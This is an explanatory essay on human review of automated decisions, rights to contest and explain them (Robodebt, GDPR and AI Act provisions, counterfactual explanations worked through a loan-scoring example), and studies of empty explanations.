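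At present, an ineffective reviewer may leave a person worse off than having no reviewer. Levitina notes that a deployer can use a human's involvement to argue that a decision was not solely automated, and then not tell the person that software was involved. The person may therefore never learn that there was anything to contest. People also have no influence over the quality of the review, because the deployer picks the reviewer, sets the workload and decides how much the reviewer can see.

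Staney (2026), in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, describes Colorado rules that shift the burden of proof to employers that use AI scores in hiring. The state's attorney general adopted the rules in November 2026, and they take effect in January 2027. If a recruiter sees an applicant's AI score before or while deciding, the state presumes that the score materially influenced the decision. The employer can rebut this with evidence about what else the recruiter looked at, how much time she had and whether she had the authority to disagree. These are close to the conditions for effective review, and the employer holds the records.

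California's new law is less specific about the reviewer. From July 2027, employers there may not discipline or fire someone based solely on an automated system's output. If they rely primarily on that output, a human must corroborate it before anyone acts on it. SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) asks what the human adds by checking the output against the system's own data. A warehouse manager who uses the same productivity log to confirm that a worker missed her target has corroborated the figure without learning that a conveyor belt was broken.

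Article 14 of the EU's AI Act names automation bias and requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to remain aware of it. Overseers can easily be warned about the bias, but it is hard to prove that one of them ignored the warning. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) explains that, for many tasks, nobody can establish the correct result independently. If two fair-minded recruiters would choose different candidates, one recruiter's agreement with the software does not show that she deferred to it.

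### Who takes the blame?

When oversight fails, blame often falls on the human closest to the machine. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the American anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In Elish's account, the human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it.

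In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. American crash investigators blamed her inattention but also criticised Uber for poor risk assessment and for doing too little about drivers who become complacent when a car drives itself. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had already decided not to charge Uber. Vasquez was at fault, but Elish's argument holds as long as such people carry more of the blame than their share of control would justify.

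The official with 200 files is in a similar position. If one of her 15 mistakes leads to an eviction, the office can blame her because she signed the decision, although managers set her workload and chose the software. The office then hides its own responsibility, and the algorithm's faults, behind a person. This is the reverse of agency laundering, which hides a person's responsibility behind an algorithm. The claimant loses in both cases, and disciplining the official does not change how the next 200 people are treated.

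The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven propose a stricter test with two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons for acting and to the facts that bear on them. Tracing requires that someone involved in designing or using the system understand what it can do and accept responsibility for its effects.

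In the benefits office, the relevant reason for stopping payments is that the claimant does not qualify. Software that treats every large deposit as wages fails the tracking condition, because it counts an insurance payment as salary. The official's signature does not satisfy the tracing condition, because she can't understand the case in 2.4 minutes and may know little about the software. A manager who had tested the software on past claims, knew its weaknesses and answered for the results could satisfy that condition without reading each file.

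This account explains how an institution can control a machine without a human in every decision. It gives less guidance on which people should have control. Software could respond faithfully to a legislature's reasons for cutting benefits, under a minister who fully understood and defended it, and still leave the claimant with no way to affect what happens to her. Crick (2026) makes a related point in *Human rights in the loop* that the agency of the person affected matters as well as the operator's, because that person needs to know that AI was involved, understand its role and have an effective way to challenge it.

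### The case for a right to contest

Contestation means challenging a decision before someone with the power to change it. It has an advantage over routine review because the person challenging the decision often has information that was missing from it. The woman whose insurer paid for fire damage, for example, can explain this herself without waiting for an official to phone her.

The American legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban argue for a right to contest automated decisions in *The Right to Contest AI* (2021). They think that American proposals concentrate too much on checking systems in advance. Such checks can reduce the error rate, but a woman who has lost her benefit can't use them to find out why or to get the money back. They model the right on due process and would add it to advance checks.

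A right to contest can take different forms. Lawmakers can write precise rules, with deadlines and steps, or looser standards that leave the details to companies and courts. They can regulate only the procedure, or also specify the grounds on which a challenge should succeed. The right to "contest the decision" in Article 22 of the GDPR is a loose standard. A company could nominally comply by providing an email address and answering challenges with a reply that repeats the original decision.

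One of their examples, American credit card law, is much more precise. A customer who disputes a charge within 60 days does not have to pay the disputed amount while the card company investigates, and the company must finish within two billing cycles. The company bears the cost of delay, so it has a reason to be quick. An equivalent rule for benefits would keep payments going until a human had decided the appeal. Some claimants would receive money they had no right to, and the office might never recover it, but claimants with valid appeals would not have to go without money for food while they waited.

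Relying on appeals as a general safeguard has drawbacks. People must know about the decision, understand it well enough to object, and have the time and confidence to do so. Those with the most to lose may be the least able to appeal. An office that receives thousands of appeals may also give them to hurried reviewers or automate the review.

### What people want from an appeal, and how often they win

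In *What's the Appeal?* (2022), Henrietta Lyons and colleagues asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithm's decision. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick result. They thought the fairest process was the one that offered the best chance of winning and a full understanding of their situation, and they also mentioned dignity. A better chance of winning does not make a process fairer, since some of the original decisions are correct, but taking part can help the reviewer get the facts right.

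People may value a chance to contest a decision whether or not a human supervised it in the first place. Mireia Yurrita and colleagues, in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023), gave 267 people a story about a loan application and varied whether there was an explanation, human oversight or a way to contest the result. Participants thought the procedure was fairer if the applicant could contest the result. The researchers found no evidence that human oversight made a difference, whereas the later experiments on judges did.

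Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues tested several kinds of appeal against account suspensions on Facebook in *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020). None of them made the platform's decisions seem fairer or more trustworthy than no appeal at all. The title, a participant's remark, suggests this is because people can file an appeal and still believe, perhaps correctly, that the company can ignore it.

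The results are more encouraging for those who appeal. KFF, an American health research organisation, studied Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide publicly funded health cover. It found that in 2023 the insurers fully or partly refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance. Patients or their doctors appealed against about 374,000 of these refusals (11.7%), and the insurers fully or partly reversed about 306,000 of the decisions appealed (81.7%). About 2.8 million refusals went unchallenged.

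The figures cover refusals by people as well as by software, and they don't show that 81.7% of all refusals were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, and doctors may send documents that the insurer had not seen. Even so, if only one in ten of the unchallenged refusals was wrong, about 280,000 patients didn't appeal for an approval they were entitled to. Those who did appeal still had to wait for treatment.

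### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when people have to disprove an automated finding. Between 2015 and 2019, the government compared the fortnightly incomes that benefit recipients had reported with their annual incomes in tax records. If they did not seem to match, it asked the person to explain. When people did not reply or could not supply enough evidence, the government often spread the annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the average.

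A simplified example shows how averaging income produced false debts. Suppose a student receives benefits for 13 fortnights while earning nothing, then finds a job and earns A$2,000 in each of the next 13. Her annual income of A$26,000 averages A$1,000 per fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of earnings above A$400, the software calculates that she was overpaid by A$300 in each of the first 13 fortnights. It gives her a debt of A$3,900, although she reported her income correctly and owes nothing.

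Before Robodebt, officials did more of the work to find out what people earned and when. Under Robodebt, people had to look for payslips that were sometimes years old, from employers who might have closed. The department also sent some letters to old addresses. People who never saw these letters could make little use of their right to respond, and might first hear of the debt when a debt collector called.

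Some people appealed and won. From March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the administrative tribunal, ruled in several cases that an average could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal against his rulings, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level. Each ruling therefore helped only the person who had brought the case, and the department kept using averages against other people for more than two years.

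The government conceded the point in November 2019 in Deanna Amato's Federal Court case. In 2021, the judge who approved a class action settlement found that the government had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission, the country's most powerful form of public inquiry, called the scheme "crude and cruel" in its 2023 report.

The averaging was a simple calculation an official could have done by hand, and human managers defended it after the tribunal rejected it. Automation let the department make the same mistake hundreds of thousands of times without paying anyone to examine the cases. An appeal system could have stopped this only if a successful appeal had obliged the department to look for other people with the same kind of debt.

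### Before, after and above the loop

In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, the British parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found that people in the UK are often unaware that AI is affecting them and their rights. The committee heard evidence of AI flagging workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. It concluded that people lack effective ways to challenge such decisions, and that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop is not meaningful involvement. Crick notes that the committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view not simply shaped by the software's output. He adds that they need the practical power to act on that view in the time available.

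The committee called for stronger rules on automated decisions in the UK's data protection law, which Parliament had loosened the year before, and for an AI bill with a single regulator. It also said the companies that create AI systems should bear more responsibility, because the organisations that use them often have less power to prevent harm. The government had two months to reply, but Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the deadline passed with no commitments.

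The EU has gone further for people who work through apps. Its 2024 Platform Work Directive requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Platforms must have enough staff to oversee their automated systems, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override a decision. Platforms may not dismiss or punish them for doing so. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

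A worker who loses an account must receive written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. The worker can then ask for a review, and the platform must give a precise written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. It must also take steps to prevent similar decisions, a duty that was missing from Robodebt. Platforms must evaluate their systems' effects with the workers' representatives at least every two years.

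These rules would have required a human decision before Uber blocked a driver, and they cover most of what a reviewer needs. They do not limit how many cases one person may handle in a day, so a platform could still give its reviewers 2.4 minutes per case. National regulators and courts will have to decide whether such a platform has enough staff.

The directive combines several kinds of human involvement, an approach the Oxford law professor Jeremias Adam-Prassl also recommends in *The Right to a Human Decision* (2026). He considers the reasons for Article 22, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that the right has failed on all of them. He would involve people before, after and above the loop rather than rely on a human in the loop alone. He and his colleagues explained these terms in a 2023 blueprint for regulating software that manages workers. Before the loop, workers receive information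 and can negotiate about a system before their employer uses it. After the loop, they can obtain a meaningful review of a decision. Above the loop, people assess the effects of the system as a whole.

Involvement above the loop could reveal mistakes that someone reviewing one file at a time cannot see. Someone comparing thousands of hiring recommendations could find the racial bias that Wilson and colleagues' participants followed, and someone reading all of Carney's rulings together could have seen that Robodebt was unlawful. Involvement before the loop gives workers a say in setting the cutoff, which a reviewer normally has to accept.

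Adam-Prassl seems to judge the right to a human decision too harshly, given that child welfare screeners and admissions officers have shown that they can control the outcome under good conditions. The other forms of involvement also can't fully replace a human who acts before the harm is done. A driver whom software wrongly blocks on a Friday may need the weekend's fares to pay her rent, and an impact assessment the following year would come too late to help her.

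## What can an explanation do for the person decided about?

An appeal is of little use to people who don't know why they lost. Three of the drivers in the Amsterdam case received notices that did not specify what they had done, so they had nothing definite to deny. Many proposals for giving people more control therefore begin with a right to an explanation. But "explanation" can mean at least four things: how the system works, which features counted, what would have changed the result, and what justifies the rule. A deployer can provide any one of these and withhold the others.

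### One refusal, four explanations

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants with this formula and lends to anyone who scores 30 or more:

score = 0.5 × income in thousands of euros + 4 × years in the job − 3 × missed payments

An applicant earns 40,000 euros, has been in her job for two years and has missed two payments. Her score is 20 + 8 − 6 = 22, so the bank refuses her. It could explain the refusal in four ways.

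| Explanation | What the bank tells her | What she can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| How the system works | The formula and the cutoff | Check the sum and predict later decisions |
| Which features counted | Income added 20 points, the job added 8 and missed payments cost 6 | See which records to check for mistakes |
| What would have changed the result | Two more years in the job would have brought her to 30 | Plan her next application |
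| What justifies the rule | Why the bank thinks it sound and fair to count these things | Argue that the rule is bad or does not suit her case |

Knowing which features counted can easily mislead her about what to do next. Income earned her the most points. But suppose the average successful applicant earns 44,000 euros, has been in the job for three years and has missed no payments, for a score of 34. Of the 12 points between them, 6 come from the missed payments, 4 from time in the job and 2 from income. In this comparison, the missed payments look like the main reason for the refusal. But even if both missed payments belonged to a stranger with the same name, correcting the record would only raise her score to 28, which is not enough by itself to get her the loan.

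The bank can give her the whole formula because it has only three terms. Even the deliberately small neural network that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained for an experiment in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* had 941 weights. An expert could run tests on such a network, but an applicant who received a list of its weights would know no more about her refusal than before.

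### The closest way to a yes

Wachter and colleagues proposed giving people a counterfactual explanation, a statement of what would have had to be different for them to get a different decision. In their example, a bank tells a man that it refused him a loan because he earns £30,000 and would have offered him one if he earned £45,000. He can use this explanation without knowing how the software works.

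There are usually many such statements, so the method looks for the one that changes the person's data least. Write the applicant's data as *x* = (40, 2, 2) and the scoring formula as *f*. The task is to find the *x′* that makes

*d*(*x*, *x′*) as small as possible, subject to *f*(*x′*) ≥ 30,

where *d* is a measure of the distance between her real data and the imagined data. Wachter and colleagues aim for an exact score, *f*(*x′*) = *y′*, instead of a minimum. With a target of 30 this gives the same answer as long as the features can change by any amount, because the closest data that pass will only just pass. Their program searches for

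arg min over *x′*, max over λ, of λ(*f*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*).

The first term grows as the score moves away from the target, and the second grows as the imagined data move away from the real data. The program keeps raising λ, the weight on the first term, until the score is close enough to the target.

The applicant needs 8 more points. She could get them by earning 16,000 euros more (0.5 × 16 = 8) or by staying two more years in her job (4 × 2 = 8). Clearing both missed payments would add only 6 points, but that would be enough if she also earned 4,000 euros more or stayed another six months.

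Which of these is closest depends on how the bank measures distance. The simplest measure adds up the changes. With income in thousands, the pay rise is a change of 16 and staying put is a change of 2, so the bank would advise her to stay. If its programmers had recorded income in tens of thousands, the pay rise would be a change of 1.6, and the bank would advise her to earn more, even though her circumstances and the bank's rule would be the same.

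Another common choice is to add up the squares of the changes, which tends to spread the change over every feature. With income in thousands again, the closest alternative then has her earning about 158 euros more, staying about 15 months longer and clearing 0.95 of a missed payment. This brings the score to 30, but nobody can clear a fraction of a missed payment.

Wachter and colleagues ran into both problems with their small network, which predicted American law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score. They searched for the changes that would give each student an average prediction. When the search used squared distances, it produced fractional and negative values for race, which the data recorded as 0 for white and 1 for Black. When they allowed only those two values, the closest alternative for one student included a grade average of 8.4, on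 a scale that normally ends at 4.

Their solution is to divide each change by how much that feature typically varies. For income, the bank would find the median income of its applicants, work out how far each applicant is from it, and take the median of those distances. This is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The distance is then

*d*(*x*, *x′*) = Σ |*x*ₖ − *x′*ₖ| / MADₖ,

where the sum runs over the features *k*. The units cancel out, so it no longer matters whether the bank records income in thousands or tens of thousands. Because the formula adds plain changes and not squares, it also favours altering few features. In the law school experiment it left every student's grade average alone.

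But the advice now depends on who else applies to the bank. If the MAD is 8,000 euros for income and two years for time in the job, the pay rise is at a distance of 16,000/8,000 = 2 and staying in her job is at 2/2 = 1, so the advice is to stay. At another bank, whose applicants have more varied incomes and more similar careers, the MADs might be 20,000 euros and one year, which would put the pay rise at 0.8 and staying at 2, so the advice would be to earn more. If more than half of the applicants have never missed a payment, the MAD for missed payments is zero, and someone at the bank has to choose a scale for that feature.

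There is no single correct measure of distance, and Wachter and colleagues do not claim to have one. They suggest that several different counterfactuals will often help people more than the single closest one, and that the selection should take account of what the person can change. For this applicant, a short list with the pay rise, the two years and the combined route would be more useful than any one of them.

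### Recourse

Recourse is a change the decision subject can make to reverse the decision. The closest counterfactual may not offer recourse. For example, a pay rise of 16,000 euros would be 40% of the applicant's salary, and few employers would agree to that.

She might get the higher income by changing employers, but then her years in the job would go back to zero. In a new job at 56,000 euros she would score 28 + 0 − 6 = 22, the same as she scores now. She would need a job at 72,000 euros to reach 30. The counterfactual about income was true only if everything else stayed the same, but the most obvious way to follow the advice also resets her years in the job.

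Wachter and colleagues accept that their method treats features as independent, but reply that models of how features affect one another are hard to build and harder to explain, and that people can also use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their data. This is a good reply for mistakes, since a wrong figure for someone's income has no effect on their years in the job. It is less convincing for someone who may spend years acting on a counterfactual as advice.

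Staying in the job for two more years is more realistic, but it depends on her employer and on the bank not changing the formula in the meantime. It also doesn't help if she needs the money for a funeral next week.

A counterfactual that offers no recourse can still be useful evidence. In the law school experiment, the closest alternatives for the Black students included being white. They could not act on that, but it showed that the network's predictions depended on race, which would give them strong grounds for a complaint. However, an explanation that does not mention race does not prove that race made no difference. The closest alternatives for the white students left race unchanged, even though the same network made their predictions.

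The law school case also shows that a counterfactual can explain a decision without justifying it. "You would have had an average prediction if you had scored higher and were white" is an accurate explanation of a rule that nobody should defend. Counting years in the job is less shocking, but a seasonal worker, or a woman who has just returned to work after nursing her father, might well ask why the bank does it. The bank would have to show that people who have been in a job longer default less often, and explain why it is fair to hold a recent start against someone who had a good reason for it. The formula and the list of points do not contain that answer, and no choice of distance would supply it.

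### Planning and speaking up

In *The Right to Explanation* (2022), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues that people have a moral right to both practical guidance and justification. She begins with Josef K., the hero of Franz Kafka's novel *The Trial*. The authorities arrest and eventually execute him, and he never learns the charge. He cannot adjust his behaviour to rules he does not know, show that officials have misapplied them, or have a say in what they are. Vredenburgh calls the ability to do these three things informed self-advocacy.

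She takes her account of rights from T. M. Scanlon, on which a right limits what decision-makers may do. It has to protect an important and widespread interest against a real threat, and do so better than the alternatives and without imposing too great a burden. She thinks the interest in self-advocacy is strong enough to support a right wherever people are subject to others' authority in an institution they cannot realistically avoid, such as a benefits office. Private institutions can also qualify if they control things people need for a decent life, which may include credit.

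To plan, people need to know the rules and what generally causes the results the rules are meant to select for. A lender, for instance, would explain what tends to make borrowers repay. Vredenburgh contrasts this kind of explanation with counterfactuals about a particular model's inputs and outputs, and her approach has the advantage of discouraging people from gaming the system. A borrower who stays in a job only to gain 8 points raises her score, perhaps without becoming more likely to repay. One who builds up savings probably does become more likely to repay, but if the formula ignores savings, she will still score 22. She therefore also needs to know the rules, and a counterfactual would show her how far short she falls.

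To contest a decision or influence a rule, people need to know the main reasons for the rule. Vredenburgh considers the objection that evidence of wrongdoing would be enough without those reasons. Kyle Behm, an American diagnosed with bipolar disorder, applied for several low-skilled service jobs in 2012 and 2013, and every employer rejected him. All the applications included personality tests, and a friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, saw that this might be discrimination and filed a complaint with the federal agency that handles such cases.

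Vredenburgh points out that most people with the same evidence would not have complained. They would not know what the test was meant to measure, or whether it measured anything relevant to the job, so they could not tell that something might be wrong. This is plausible, but Behm's complaint went ahead because his father knew the law. The employers never gave the family an explanation.

Vredenburgh takes a similar view of expert help when she discusses the cost of a right to explanation. An accurate explanation may be too complicated to use, a simple one may be too inaccurate, and writing a different one for each person would be very expensive. She proposes that decision-makers give a general account of their rules and provide free experts to help people apply it. Before the American state of Indiana automated its welfare system, claimants could phone a caseworker and learn which document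 or signature was missing. Afterwards, they received refusals for "failure to cooperate".

She gives Robodebt as a case in which a general explanation was enough, because people who knew that the government had averaged their annual income could see why their debts were wrong. A general explanation works when the rule is at fault, but it would not help someone whose record contains another person's crimes, because the data would be false even if the rule were good.

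Vredenburgh would forbid a system whose decisions can harm people or deprive them of something they are entitled to if nobody can explain how to comply with the rules behind those decisions. She would tolerate vaguer explanations for a single job application, where the applicant can try elsewhere. Her ban could lead to more mistakes if the inexplicable software were also the most accurate. The office with 10,000 claims would make 400 more mistakes if it returned the decisions to its staff, and some of the people affected might have preferred a correct decision to one they could understand.

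### Understanding what happened

A person may want an explanation even when she can do nothing with it. In *What We Informationally Owe Each Other*, a chapter of *Algorithms and Autonomy*, Rubel, Castro and Pham try to account for this by comparing two victims of background checks.

Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, applied for housing assistance, which led to a false background report about her. The Red Cross also turned her down for a job because an instant check by another company, ChoicePoint, gave her a drug charge that belonged to a Catherine Taylor in Illinois. ChoicePoint held her address and Social Security number, which would have distinguished the two women, but the instant check did not use them. The company said it could not alter the sources of its data, so its next instant report would contain the same charge. At least ten other companies were circulating false reports about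 her.

The other victim, Carmen Arroyo, wanted her son Mikhail to live with her after a 2015 accident left him unable to walk, speak or look after himself. Her landlord checked him with CrimSAFE, a tenant-screening program. The report indicated that he had a disqualifying record but gave no date, offence or outcome, and the manager turned him down. Mikhail had never been convicted of a crime. Taylor at least knew which charge she had to disprove, but neither Arroyo nor the manager knew what Mikhail was supposed to have done.

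Rubel and colleagues base part of what the two women were owed on practical agency, the ability to act effectively on one's values. People have a claim to information about a system that has restricted what they can do in an important part of life, if the information would help them correct or soften the effects. The claim is stronger if the system makes errors and purports to judge people on things they are responsible for, such as crimes. Rubel and colleagues add a claim to have false data corrected, because Taylor could identify the mistake but companies refused to fix it.

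They base the rest on cognitive agency, the ability to form one's own view of what has happened and how to feel about it. The American philosopher Thomas Hill argued that even a kind lie can wrong someone who would have acted the same had she known the truth, because it keeps her from understanding her own situation. Withholding information can do the same. Arroyo learned the reason for the refusal too late to do anything useful about it, but she still had a claim to know that it came from an automated check that had ignored her son's condition. An argument from self-advocacy alone would have given her a much weaker claim to that explanation. She did not need the technical details to understand what had happened.

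A court can also meet one of the two claims without meeting the other. Rubel and colleagues think Eric Loomis, the Wisconsin defendant, needed to know whether the data behind his risk score were accurate and why he received that score, perhaps through a counterfactual, so that he could decide whether and how to appeal. But they accept that the courts respected his cognitive agency, because the sentencing judge gave his own reasons for the sentence.

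One objection is that this argument applies too widely, since software affects almost everything we do. Rubel and colleagues answer that the claims arise only when the stakes are high, and that other interests can outweigh them. They exclude music recommendations and regard insurance prices as borderline. They also concede that most people will probably never use the information, but compare this with medicine, where few patients refuse treatment but doctors must still inform them all. The comparison supports making explanations available to everyone, but it doesn't show that a bank must send each applicant a long report, which would be expensive and might go unread.

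### Explanation as dignified treatment

Aviva de Groot, a legal scholar who worked on automated decisions at Tilburg University, also takes medicine as her model. In *AI-infused decisions*, de Groot (2019) recalls that doctors used to decide for their patients on the principle that the doctor knows best. Informed consent changed this by requiring doctors to show patients what medical knowledge covers and what its limits are. De Groot connects this change with dignity, which she regards as mutual, so that people who withhold humane treatment from others lose some of their own dignity too.

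On this view, an explanation is something two people do together, and the person explaining has obligations. A loan officer who says "the system scored you at 22" but cannot say why the bank counts years in the job is like a doctor who prescribes a drug without knowing what it does. She should at least admit that she doesn't know. The admission won't get the applicant a loan, but it treats the applicant as someone entitled to an honest answer, and it may lead the officer to ask her managers for a better one.

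De Groot also warns that merely giving people a right ignores whether they can use it. In her doctoral thesis, *Care to explain* (2023), she develops this into duties for the people who explain decisions. She treats explanation as a way of making knowledge, and asks whether explainers respect the other person as someone who has knowledge and rights. For example, a claimant may know that the office has misunderstood something about her life, but an official who only recites the result will not learn this from her.

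The thesis tests Dutch rules on administrative and medical decisions, which are often held up as examples of dignified explanation. De Groot finds that these rules neglect important parts of decision-making and have served less privileged people badly, both before and after automation. She has since tried out the duties she proposes in workshops at two public agencies. *Move forward or break ranks* (De Groot, 2025) describes them as a way for officials to work out what they need to know, and which gaps in their knowledge should make them refuse to go along with a decision.

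If officials explained decisions badly long before they had software, it is unclear why automated decisions should carry a special duty to explain. Jongepier and Keymolen, in *Explanation and agency*, see no special reason for a right to an explanation just because a machine made the decision. Vredenburgh agrees that the right to an explanation she defends applies to any opaque bureaucracy. Software may still make the duty more urgent, since it can refuse thousands of people without anyone being able to tell them why, but it only makes the same problem more common.

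The philosophers Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg are more sceptical and reject a general right to an explanation. According to MINT Research's notice of their 2025 paper, *No right to an explanation*, they argue that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, although explanations can sometimes serve important purposes. Taylor's case partly supports their view, because she most needed the companies to correct her record. A prompt correction would have helped her more than an explanation that left the error in place. But she had to learn what was wrong before she could ask for a correction.

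### The right in European law

For years lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. Article 22 does not list an explanation among its safeguards. Only Recital 71, which is not binding, mentions one. Article 15, however, lets people ask an organisation for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision.

Wachter and colleagues read this as a right to a general overview of the system, not to the reasons for a particular decision. They recommended counterfactuals partly because companies could offer them without waiting for the law to change or revealing trade secrets. In *Enslaving the Algorithm*, Edwards and Veale (2018) called the provisions on automated decisions a "strange mishmash" that did not firmly establish a right to an explanation, though they thought Article 15 might prove more useful than Article 22.

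With a simple system, an overview can also provide the reason for a particular decision. Rubel and colleagues cite the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles, who observe that a complete description of a system can be enough to work out its individual decisions if the same data always give the same result. The loan applicant can calculate her 22 from the formula, but she could not work out a large neural network's decision by hand.

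France already had a more precise rule for its public authorities. Edwards and Veale explain that, under a 2016 law and a 2017 decree, a person can ask an authority that used an algorithm in a decision about her how far the algorithm contributed, which data it processed and where they came from, what operations it carried out, and which parameters and, where appropriate, weights it applied to her case. The rule also covers decisions that officials made with the software's help. If the bank in the example were a French public loan office, the applicant could ask for the 0.5, the 4 and the −3. The list does not include the authority's reasons for choosing those weights, and the law does not apply to private lenders.

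The EU's Court of Justice settled much of the argument about the GDPR on 27 February 2025, in a case over a 10-euro-a-month phone contract. An Austrian mobile operator refused the contract to a customer known as CK because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. Yet her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). An Austrian court ruled that the agency had broken the GDPR by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The court that had to enforce this ruling then asked the Court of Justice what the agency had to do.

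The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK is entitled to an explanation of how the agency reached its result about her. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a way that lets her understand which of her data it used and how. Simply sending her the algorithm would not be concise or intelligible enough. It could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have led to a different result. Wachter and colleagues had proposed something very similar eight years earlier.

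The judgment also limits the use of trade secrecy. An agency that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is involved. SCHUFA refused to tell OQ which items had counted and how heavily. She would have been in a much stronger position after this ruling, though she might still not have seen the full formula.

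CK can now find out how the agency used her data, but the explanation the court described does not cover whether the agency had good reason to use it that way. For example, the agency could tell her that a recent change of address had lowered her rating without explaining why a change of address should count against her. Article 15 also guarantees this information only for automated decisions that Article 22 covers, so a lender whose staff genuinely decide for themselves may not have to provide it.

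Article 86 of the EU's AI Act partly fills that gap. It entitles people to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers most of the uses of AI that the Act lists as high-risk, including assessing creditworthiness, selecting job applicants and deciding who is eligible for public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies even if a human made the final decision, as long as it was based on the system's output. The Act does not define "main elements", but they might include the deployer's reasons for the decision, which would bring Article 86 closer to a right to a justification.

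Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general starting date in the original Act. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules on high-risk systems. For the uses that Article 86 covers, the postponement would last until December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not change the date of Article 86, but it would postpone the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. Where those rules do not yet apply, a bank could argue that its software is not legally high-risk and that it owes no explanation under Article 86. An applicant could reply that lawmakers would have postponed the right too if they had meant to. Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right, so someone in CK's position would rely on Article 15 of the GDPR in any case. The delay matters most to people who were refused by a loan officer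 who had seen a score.

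## When does an explanation give only the appearance of agency?

A bank can explain why it refused an applicant and leave her believing that she has gained some control, when she has no more power than before. This can happen when the explanation contains no information or is wrong about what produced the decision. It can also happen when the explanation names something she can't change, or a change that no longer helps by the time she has made it. The explanation may also make her feel responsible for a result that other people designed.

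### Reasons without content

The best-known evidence that people accept empty reasons comes from an experiment at a university photocopier. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) describe how experimenters asked 120 people who were about to make copies to let them go first. Some people heard only the request. Others also heard a real reason, "because I'm in a rush". The rest heard "because I have to make copies", which sounds like a reason but adds no information. Langer and colleagues called this "placebic" information. The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and big if the experimenter had more.

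| Reason given | Agreed to a small favour | Agreed to a big favour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 24% |
| "because I have to make copies" | 93% | 24% |
| "because I'm in a rush" | 94% | 42% |

Only 15 or 16 people heard each version of the small request, so the jump in agreement from 60% to 93% is the difference between nine people and 14. Popular accounts nonetheless often treat this result as proof that any reason will do. *Mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, combines the small and big favours and finds that the empty reason raised agreement by 12.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 11, which could easily be chance. It also quotes a 1985 paper by Folkes that failed to replicate the result, although with different wording. Even taken at face value, the experiment suggests that empty reasons would not soothe a rejected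 borrower, because they made no difference to big favours and a refused loan matters far more to her than a wait at the copier.

People might be easier to satisfy when a computer gives the reason, since few expect to understand it. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and colleagues asked 30 people to use a mock nutrition app to plan meals for their mother, who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm."

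Nine people who saw empty explanations and ten who saw real ones agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations, compared with two who saw none. Eight people with empty explanations felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six with real ones. When the app recommended salad for lunch, four people in each group with explanations chose it, and nobody without an explanation did. However, the empty explanation included a promise of "the best result", which may have persuaded people more than the empty reason did. All 30 participants were Germans with a background in computing, and the stakes were low, since the worst outcome was giving their mother a lunch she disliked.

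Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Beyond Satisfaction*, tested 189 Americans on a harder task, choosing the age at which imaginary people should start drawing their state pension. During practice, a third of the participants got no explanations, and another third got empty ones, for example that starting at 70 would pay this person the most. The rest were told why, for example that the person would live a long time, so it was worth waiting for higher monthly payments. In the test that followed, participants who had received useful explanations were off by 2.5 years on average, compared with 3.1 for those who had received empty ones and 2.9 for those who had received none. Yet people liked the software's help equally well whether its explanations were useful or empty. A bank that surveyed only its customers' satisfaction could not tell whether its explanations were useful.

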